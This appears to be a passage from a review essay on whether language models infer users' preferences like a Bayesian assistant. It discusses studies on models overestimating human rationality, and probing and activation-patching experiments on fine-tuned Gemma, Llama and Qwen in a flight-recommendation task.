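A language model could also fail with real users because it assumes they choose more rationally than they do. Liu and colleagues tested this with gambles, such as a choice between a certain $5 and an even chance of $10. They asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems, each with data from at least 15 people. They compared the predictions with people's actual choices and with the rational choice, defined as the gamble with the highest expected value.

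The table gives rank correlations when the models reasoned step by step, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Who predicts or chooses | Correlation with the rational rule | Correlation with people's real choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
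| People | 0.48 | – |

All five models predicted that people would choose more rationally than they do, and the strongest models overestimated people's rationality the most. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, it predicted less rational choices, which were closer to what people had actually chosen. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' predictions didn't match either the rational rule or people's actual choices very well, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all.

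A second experiment is closer to the flight task, because it tests what models infer about a preference from a choice. The models saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged which ones gave the strongest evidence that the person liked a particular sweet. For instance, someone who takes one sweet over two others probably likes it a lot. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking and 0.95 with a rational model's. The models share the human error of interpreting other people's choices as if they were rational. The correlation with people's ranking was lower, at 0.87, when the items were electric shocks.

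An assistant with this habit would read too much into a careless choice, much as the Bayesian assistant does. But the experiment presented each of its 47 choices separately, so it can't show what a model does when a user's fifth choice contradicts the first four. It also didn't test Gemma, and its choices involved gambles and sweets rather than flights. More worryingly, step-by-step reasoning made the models predict more rational choices. Reasoning models may well be better at inferring preferences from consistent users, but this result suggests testing them on inconsistent users too, since they might be more inclined to treat mistakes as deliberate.

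All of these models date from 2024. Priyadarshini's more recent *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are* describes a study that found the same tendency in strategic situations, but a short news item is weak evidence. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) studied models' own decisions rather than their predictions about people. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers became more human-like on tasks about preferences, while on tasks about beliefs the advanced large models often gave rational answers. The preference result contrasts with Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o, asked to choose between gambles as a person would, followed the rational rule closely (a correlation of 0.90). Newer models may have a more realistic picture of how people choose, but a model can make human-like choices without predicting them from its users. A flight test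 with users who make mistakes at a known rate would measure those predictions directly, by showing how much one unusual choice changes the model's next recommendation.

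## What the fine-tuned models compute inside

Bayesian-tuned Gemma usually recommends the same flight as the Bayesian assistant, but it may not reach its answer in the same way. In the eight-user example, the similarity rule from the discussion of transfer also mostly matches the assistant's recommendations, without using probabilities. Qiu and colleagues left the question of how the model reaches its answer to future work. They suggested looking for beliefs in the network's internal activity, then changing that activity to see the effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues did both with the same fine-tuned models.

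Many different beliefs about a user can lead to the same recommendation, so a model can make the right recommendation even if it encodes the wrong beliefs. The researchers therefore set four requirements. A model should make the same recommendations as the Bayesian assistant, encode the same beliefs about the user, base its recommendations on those beliefs, and use the assistant's rule to turn beliefs into recommendations. The results below are for Gemma 2 9B unless another model is named.

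### Recommendations when the evidence changes

To see whether the models respond to evidence as the Bayesian assistant does, the researchers changed the test conversations in three ways. One set reorders the first four rounds, which shouldn't affect a Bayesian's inferences. In the low-noise set, one of the user's choices is random, and in the high-noise set, three are. The two Gemma columns below give Bayes accuracy, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients for the three altered sets.

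| Test set | Bayesian assistant's direct accuracy (%) | Bayesian-tuned Gemma (%) | Oracle-tuned Gemma (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 81 | 84 | 69 |
| Shuffled | 81 | about 84 | about 68 |
| Low noise | 68 | about 86 | about 64 |
| High noise | 42 | about 77 | about 59 |

Only the drop under high noise is statistically significant. Tsvilodub and colleagues count both fine-tuned models as meeting the first requirement because both respond to the changes roughly as the Bayesian assistant does, although one model agrees with the assistant much more often than the other.

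The shuffled test is weaker than it looks because it compares only averages. The Bayesian assistant recommends the same flight in either order, and Bayesian-tuned Gemma's recommendations match the assistant's about 84% of the time in both orders. So at least 68% of Gemma's recommendations are the same in both orders, but up to 32% could differ without changing the average.

The high-noise result is also hard to interpret. The assistant identifies the user's real favourite only 42% of the time in that condition, so a model that agrees with it is usually copying a wrong answer. The paper also doesn't explain how the assistant handles random choices, which can leave its usual posterior undefined. The researchers describe the assistant's beliefs on the noisy sets as flatter, so it presumably used a softer likelihood or some kind of reset, which would lead to different recommendations.

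### How sure the models are

A language model gives a probability to each of the digits 1, 2 and 3 before it names a flight. On average, Bayesian-tuned Gemma gives its chosen flight a probability of 74%, compared with 72% for oracle-tuned Gemma and 46% for the Bayesian assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that the models are more decisive than the assistant and may be less sensitive to fine differences in uncertainty.

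However, the assistant's 46% is an expected reward converted into a probability, not its confidence that the user wants the flight. The assistant only names the flight with the highest expected reward, so the researchers had to do the conversion. They used the exponential rule that also describes imperfect human choices, with the posterior mean as the weights. The 46% is for β = 1, and a larger β puts more probability on the flight with the highest expected reward. In the eight-user example, after the user has picked A, the expected rewards of D, E and F are 0, −0.275 and −0.55. The rule gives D a probability of 43% with β = 1 and 69% with β = 4. But D has the highest reward under three of the four remaining reward functions, so the actual probability that the user wants D is 75%.

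The researchers tried whole-number values of β from 0 to 10 and found that 4 matched the two models best. The choice of β therefore explains much of the gap between 46% and 74%. Comparing each model's confidence with its accuracy is more informative. Bayesian-tuned Gemma's direct accuracy after five rounds is 76%, so its average confidence of 74% is about right. Oracle-tuned Gemma's accuracy is 61%, so its average confidence of 72% is 11 points too high. The comparison is rough because the accuracies come from Qiu and colleagues' test and the confidence figures from the later study. Still, it suggests that only the oracle-tuned model is clearly overconfident about the user.

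Each training label is only a flight number, so neither model learned its confidence from explicit probabilities. Training on the probability of each flight would convey uncertainty directly, but neither study reports trying this.

Bayesian-tuned Gemma disagrees with the Bayesian assistant mostly when the assistant's probabilities for the flights are nearly even. When those probabilities become more even by one standard deviation, the odds that the model agrees with the assistant fall by about two thirds. For oracle-tuned Gemma, the odds fall by about 40%, so more of its errors occur where one flight is clearly better.

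### Reading beliefs off the network

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for beliefs about the user's preferences inside the fine-tuned network while it was recommending flights. Asking the model about those preferences wouldn't show what it uses to make recommendations, because it might compute an answer only when asked.

Gemma processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it holds a long list of numbers, called activations, which its 42 layers revise one after another. A linear probe takes the activations at one token and one layer, multiplies each by a fixed number and adds up the results. The researchers trained their probes to reproduce the probability that the Bayesian assistant assigns to each of the five possible weights on a feature. A probe this simple can do little inference itself, so if it succeeds, the network has probably done most of the inference.

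To score a probe, the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With p for the assistant's probabilities and q for the decoded ones, it is

D = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w))

where the sum runs over the five weights w. A perfect match gives 0. Suppose that the assistant considers weights of −1 and −0.5 on price equally probable and has ruled out the others. A probe that gives these two weights 70% and 20%, and a weight of zero the remaining 10%, has a divergence of 0.29 (using natural logarithms). A probe that gives each of the five weights 20% has a divergence of 0.92.

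The Bayesian assistant uses its beliefs after four rounds to recommend a flight in the fifth. For these beliefs, the probes' lowest divergence is 0.25 in Bayesian-tuned Gemma and 0.40 in oracle-tuned Gemma. Assigning every weight a probability of 20% would give a divergence of about 0.62 for departure time, duration and price, and 0.77 for stops, or 0.66 on average. The probes' divergence is about 60% below this average in the Bayesian-tuned model and 40% below it in the oracle-tuned one. Results are nearly identical across the four features, so no single feature explains the difference between the models.

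Probes can read the beliefs in the fine-tuned models from about the middle of the network onward. Up to layer 15, no probe does better than assigning equal probabilities. The divergence then drops sharply in both fine-tuned models between about layers 17 and 25, and stays low through the last layer. In original Gemma, the probes do about as well as equal probabilities at every layer, and sometimes worse.

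If original Gemma's network contains almost no readable belief about the user, as the probes suggest, fine-tuning must have added much more than a way to express one. In their limitations section, Tsvilodub and colleagues also describe the decoded beliefs as installed by fine-tuning. Their discussion, however, connects the results with the view that fine-tuning mostly changes how a model expresses information it already holds.

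### What the probes can't show

The researchers also report decoding the other two parts of Bayes' rule, the likelihood and the posterior, but this evidence is weaker. By "posterior" they mean the assistant's belief after the user's fifth choice. The best divergence for it is 0.35 in Bayesian-tuned Gemma and 0.45 in oracle-tuned Gemma. However, the three places in the text where they describe reading the activations all come before that choice, so the models couldn't yet have updated on it.

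The probe can still do fairly well because, under Bayes' rule, the current belief equals the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities. In the eight-user example, the probability of a weight of −1 on duration is 3/4 after the user picks A. It will fall to 2/3 if the user then picks D (probability 3/4) and rise to 1 if the user picks E (probability 1/4). The weighted average is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/4. The best prediction of the assistant's belief after round 5 is therefore its belief after round 4, which the first probe already decodes.

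As a stand-in for the likelihood, the researchers used the change in the Bayesian assistant's beliefs between rounds 3 and 4, which they tried to predict from the change in the network's activations. The correlation was 0.59 for Bayesian-tuned Gemma and 0.53 for oracle-tuned Gemma. This is some evidence that the networks respond to each new choice, but a change in belief depends on the prior as well as the likelihood, and the two correlations hardly differ.

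The decoded beliefs pass the shuffled test, again on average. With noisy users, they are much sharper than the assistant's, and the divergence for Bayesian-tuned Gemma rises to 0.52 under low noise and 0.58 under high noise. When the researchers flattened the decoded probabilities by raising them to the power of about 0.2, the divergence fell to 0.08 and 0.06. They suspect, perhaps rightly, that the sharpness comes from training the probes on conversations without noise. But the correction is drastic, turning a weight ten times as probable as another into one only 1.6 times as probable. If the assistant's beliefs are nearly flat on these sets, almost any belief flattened this much would match them well.

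A more serious problem is that the quality of the decoded belief didn't predict the model's behaviour. The model's flight probabilities were no closer to the Bayesian assistant's in conversations where the probe found a more accurate belief, and a regression on belief quality and model type explained only 2% of the variation. When the researchers instead decoded the network's developing preference among the three flights, the same kind of regression explained 46%. Late in the network, however, this preference is nearly the final answer, which makes the higher figure less impressive.

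Tsvilodub and colleagues argue, reasonably, that this doesn't show that beliefs are irrelevant. A large error in a belief may leave the ranking of the flights unchanged, while a small error may reverse the order of two nearly tied flights. But this does mean that being able to read beliefs from a model doesn't establish that the model uses them. A network could contain an accurate estimate of the user's price preferences and recommend flights without using it.

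### Changing a belief to see whether the recommendation follows

To test whether the beliefs matter, the researchers replaced part of the network's activations, a method called activation patching. It works as follows:

1. They choose a feature and a direction, such as a preference for cheap flights, and find the 500 training examples in which the Bayesian assistant's beliefs lean furthest that way.
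2. They run the model on these examples and average its activations at each layer. The average v serves as a template for the belief.
3. In a test conversation, they mix the template into the activations at the token where the user reveals the fourth choice and at the next 32 tokens. They do this in eight neighbouring layers, 18 to 25. The new activations are h′ = (1 − α)h + αv with α = 0.5, so they are half original and half template.
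4. They let the model recommend a flight in round 5, and compare its answer with what the Bayesian assistant would recommend if it became certain of the same strong preference.

In the eight-user example, after the user picks A, the assistant's mean weights are −0.75 on duration and 0.25 on price, and it recommends D. If someone sets its price weight to −1, the expected rewards become −1.125 for D, −0.4 for E and −1.175 for F, so the recommendation should change to E. Setting the price weight to 1 instead leaves D as the best option, so the recommendation should stay the same.

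In the real test, the assistant's recommendation changes in 31% to 38% of the 624 conversations, depending on the feature and direction. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model switches to the right flight when it should switch and how often it keeps its answer when it should keep it. A model that never changes its answer would get 50%.

Bayesian-tuned Gemma's balanced accuracy is 77% and varies little between features. A random template of the same size barely changed its recommendations, so the effect comes from the template's content, not just from disturbing the network. This is the study's best evidence that the model's recommendations depend on something like a belief about the user. When the patch fails, the model usually keeps its old answer. When the model should change its answer and does, it picks the right one of the other two flights about 84% of the time.

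Oracle-tuned Gemma's balanced accuracy is only 52% in the main text, although the eight results in the appendix average 54%. The researchers conclude that this model doesn't use the beliefs that the probes find in it. But they chose the layers, the number of tokens and the strength of the patch by experimenting on Bayesian-tuned Gemma. Oracle-tuned Gemma might use its beliefs at other layers or respond to a stronger patch, and ruling that out would require a separate search for the best settings.

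### A belief spread over many tokens

The settings matter a lot even for Bayesian-tuned Gemma. The table shows some results from the search, in which the researchers patched in a preference for long flights in 200 conversations.

| Tokens after the user's choice | Layers | Strength α | Switches correctly (%) | Stays correctly (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 94 | 55 |
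| 4 | 8 | 1 | 28 | 98 | 63 |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 78 | 87 | 83 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 89 | 75 |
| 32 | 8 | 0.5 | 82 | 85 | 83 |
| 32 | 8 | 1 | 96 | 77 | 86 |

Patching 32 tokens in a single layer works fairly well, while patching only a few tokens does little, even at full strength in eight layers. Information about the traveller's taste in flight times is evidently spread over many tokens. The researchers preferred half strength because a full-strength patch makes the model switch more often when it shouldn't.

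Some of the patch's effect may come from changing how the network represents the first new flight. The next message begins soon after the user's choice, so the 32 patched tokens probably include part of that flight's description. The random template is evidence against ordinary blurring as the cause, but a template for "long flights" could make the flight itself look longer. Patching only the tokens before the new flights would help show how much of the effect comes from changing the flight's representation.

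The patch also works only in the layers where beliefs first become readable. In the upper layers, the probes can still decode the belief, but changing it no longer affects the recommendation, probably because the information has already passed to later tokens.

Okcu and colleagues found a similar gap between what probes can read and what edits can control when they tested gpt-oss-20b in a grid world with a locked door. Before the model began reasoning, their probes could identify with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Yet the edits they tried to its activations during reasoning had only a limited effect on its next move. Transplanting written reasoning from another decision had a much larger effect, and the move usually followed the transplanted text. The model and task are very different from those in the flight experiments, but the result supports the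 same caution about probes.

Patching gives weaker results in the other two model families. Bayesian-tuned Llama still shows an effect, but Bayesian-tuned Qwen scores close to the 50% expected of a model that never changes its answer. So there is no good evidence that Qwen bases its recommendations on the belief that the probes decode, even though Bayesian teaching made those recommendations much more accurate. Qwen may store the belief in a form that this kind of patch can't change, or it may make its recommendations without using the belief.

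### Swapping beliefs between the models

The difference between the two Gemma models could come from the quality of their beliefs or from how they use those beliefs. To find out which, Tsvilodub and colleagues made templates from one model and patched them into the other.

| Model that makes the recommendation | Its own template (%) | The other model's template (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian-tuned Gemma | 77 | 61 |
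| Oracle-tuned Gemma | 52 | 61 |

Oracle-tuned Gemma's balanced accuracy rises by nine points with a template from the Bayesian-tuned model. This suggests that oracle-tuned Gemma can make some use of a better, clearer belief. But it stays 16 points below Bayesian-tuned Gemma with the same template, so the two models must differ in more than the belief's content.

The drop in the other direction is harder to interpret. Oracle-tuned Gemma's template may contain a worse belief, as the researchers argue, or a decent belief in a slightly different internal format. Both models started from the same network and received only about 49 adjustments, so their formats are probably similar, though perhaps not identical. A mismatch could lower scores in both directions, but it couldn't explain why oracle-tuned Gemma does better with the Bayesian-tuned model's template than with its own. That improvement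 is therefore the more convincing half of the experiment.

The templates are averages over 500 conversations, so the swap transfers a typical strong preference on one feature, not what one model has inferred about a particular user. Original Gemma doesn't respond to these templates (52% on the four settings tested), which fits the idea that fine-tuning also taught the network how to use a belief.

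### "As Bayesian as their beliefs allow"

The last requirement concerns the step from beliefs to recommendations. The researchers took the four beliefs that the probes decoded from each network, calculated the mean weights and applied the Bayesian assistant's exact choice rule. This is the procedure for belief-based accuracy, except that it uses decoded beliefs instead of stated ones and counts the Bayesian assistant's recommendation as the right answer. If the resulting recommendations match the Bayesian assistant's much more often than the model's own recommendations do, the model must be failing to use some of the information in its network.

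In the table, the models' own scores for Llama and Qwen are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Model's own Bayes accuracy (%) | Exact rule with decoded beliefs (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, Bayesian-tuned | 84 | 86 | 2 |
| Gemma, oracle-tuned | 69 | 78 | 9 |
| Llama, Bayesian-tuned | 83 | 86 | 3 |
| Llama, oracle-tuned | 72 | 82 | 10 |
| Qwen, Bayesian-tuned | 73 | 80 | 7 |
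| Qwen, oracle-tuned | 68 | 74 | 6 |

Applying the exact choice rule to Bayesian-tuned Gemma's decoded beliefs would hardly improve its choices. Gemma disagrees with the Bayesian assistant on 16% of option sets, and the exact rule would disagree on 14%. The researchers conclude that the remaining errors come almost entirely from imperfect beliefs, which is why the paper's title calls the models "as Bayesian as their beliefs allow". But for oracle-tuned Gemma, the exact rule would raise agreement with the Bayesian assistant by nine points.

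These figures also allow a rough division of the 15-point gap between the two Gemma models. Eight points come from better beliefs (86 minus 78), and seven come from using them better (a shortfall of two points instead of nine). The stated beliefs give the same division. Bayesian-tuned Gemma's direct accuracy is 15 points higher than oracle-tuned Gemma's and its belief-based accuracy is eight points higher, which leaves seven points for better use. The exact match is partly luck, since one comparison uses the assistant's recommendations as the right answers and the other uses the users' choices. But it is reassuring that asking the models for their beliefs and probing them lead to such similar conclusions.

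Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma, with more of the gap due to better use of its beliefs. Qwen doesn't show this pattern, because the exact rule improves both Qwen models by about the same amount. Bayesian teaching therefore seems to have given Qwen better beliefs without teaching it to use them better than oracle teaching did. The title's claim fits Gemma and Llama, but not Qwen.

Qwen's decoded beliefs are still surprisingly good. After Bayesian teaching, they lead to the assistant's recommendation 80% of the time, while its stated beliefs lead to the user's favourite only 36% of the time, about as often as guessing. Qwen's network evidently contains information about the user that its answers to questions about preferences don't reflect. Asking an assistant like this questions would be a poor way to find out what it has inferred about a traveller.

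### How firm the limit is

"As their beliefs allow" covers only the beliefs that a linear probe can read. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge that the probes give only a lower bound on the information in a network. If a more flexible probe could decode beliefs that matched the assistant's recommendations 95% of the time, Bayesian-tuned Gemma would fall 11 points short of what its beliefs allow instead of two, and the title would be wrong. The small gap may therefore reflect the limits of the probe as much as the quality of Gemma's reasoning.

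The model and the program can also make different decisions despite similar scores. If they agree with the assistant on 84% and 86% of option sets, they could disagree with each other on up to 30%. The divergence between the program's flight probabilities and the model's is 0.11 for Bayesian-tuned Gemma and 0.35 for oracle-tuned Gemma, so the Bayesian-tuned model is fairly close to the program. The researchers suggest that part of the remaining difference comes from noise in how the networks represent the flights on offer. For example, a model that misjudges a flight's duration can make a bad recommendation even if its beliefs about the user's preferences are perfect.

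A direct test would change the network's representation of the flights, or of the scores it gives them, and check whether the recommendation changes in the way expected reward predicts. The study intervenes only on beliefs and applies the choice rule outside the network. It shows how well Gemma converts beliefs into recommendations but not the mechanism, so the researchers count this requirement as only partly met.

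### Whether the network updates round by round

An exact Bayesian program can reach its posterior by two routes. It can update its belief after every round and then discard the evidence, or it can keep all the evidence and combine it when it needs a recommendation:

P(θ | all choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(choice 1 | θ) × P(choice 2 | θ) × …

The two routes give identical results but require information to flow differently. In a language model, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues blocked some of this movement with masks that each left only one route open. In the round-by-round mask, a recommendation can draw only on feedback from the round just before it, so anything learned in round 1 has to pass through each later round. In the all-at-once mask, the fifth recommendation can draw directly on every earlier round, but the earlier rounds can't exchange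 information with one another.

Bayesian-tuned Gemma's Bayes accuracy falls from 84% to 68% with the all-at-once mask and to 56% with the round-by-round mask. Blocking the same number of tokens at random reduces it to between 28% and 38%, about chance, so both masks preserve some of the important connections. The network seems to depend more on going back to all the evidence than on keeping a running belief. This fits the patching results, since a network that keeps no running belief has no single place where patching could change its belief.

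Both masks lower Gemma's performance, though. If Gemma only multiplied likelihoods at the end, no information would need to pass between the earlier rounds, and the all-at-once mask should have had little effect. Gemma may use a mixture of both routes. But it was never trained with any connections blocked, so part of each drop may come from disrupting computations unrelated to beliefs. In Llama and Qwen, the round-by-round mask again lowers performance more, but the difference between the masks is smaller.

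### Whether a simpler rule could pass the same tests

The similarity rule combines all the evidence at once by summing the differences between chosen and rejected flights, so the order of the rounds doesn't affect the result. A network that followed this rule would hold an estimate of the user's weight on each feature, which a linear probe could read and a patch could change. It would therefore behave much like Bayesian-tuned Gemma in most of these experiments. It is unknown whether it could agree with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time.

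The probes try to recover a probability for each of the five weights, not just an estimate. But estimates and probabilities are closely related in this task. If the sum of differences strongly suggests that a user wants cheap flights, the assistant has usually ruled out most other preferences on price. A probe could learn that connection from its training data and produce reasonable probabilities even if the network holds only estimates.

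The probes also test each feature separately, whereas the Bayesian assistant tracks complete reward functions. In the eight-user example, only the weights (−1, −1) remain after the user picks A and then E, so the assistant gives a 100% probability that the user wants short flights. A program that kept separate probabilities for duration and price after round 1 would still give (0, −1) a probability of 25% after round 2, leaving only a 75% probability that the user wants short flights.

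Researchers could search the existing test data for conversations in which the right answer depends on knowing which combinations of preferences the user has ruled out. If Bayesian-tuned Gemma agreed with the Bayesian assistant as often in these conversations as in others, that would be good evidence that it tracks combinations. If it instead made the same errors as a program that keeps a separate belief about each of the four preferences, its inference would be simpler than the assistant's, even if the two agree well on average.
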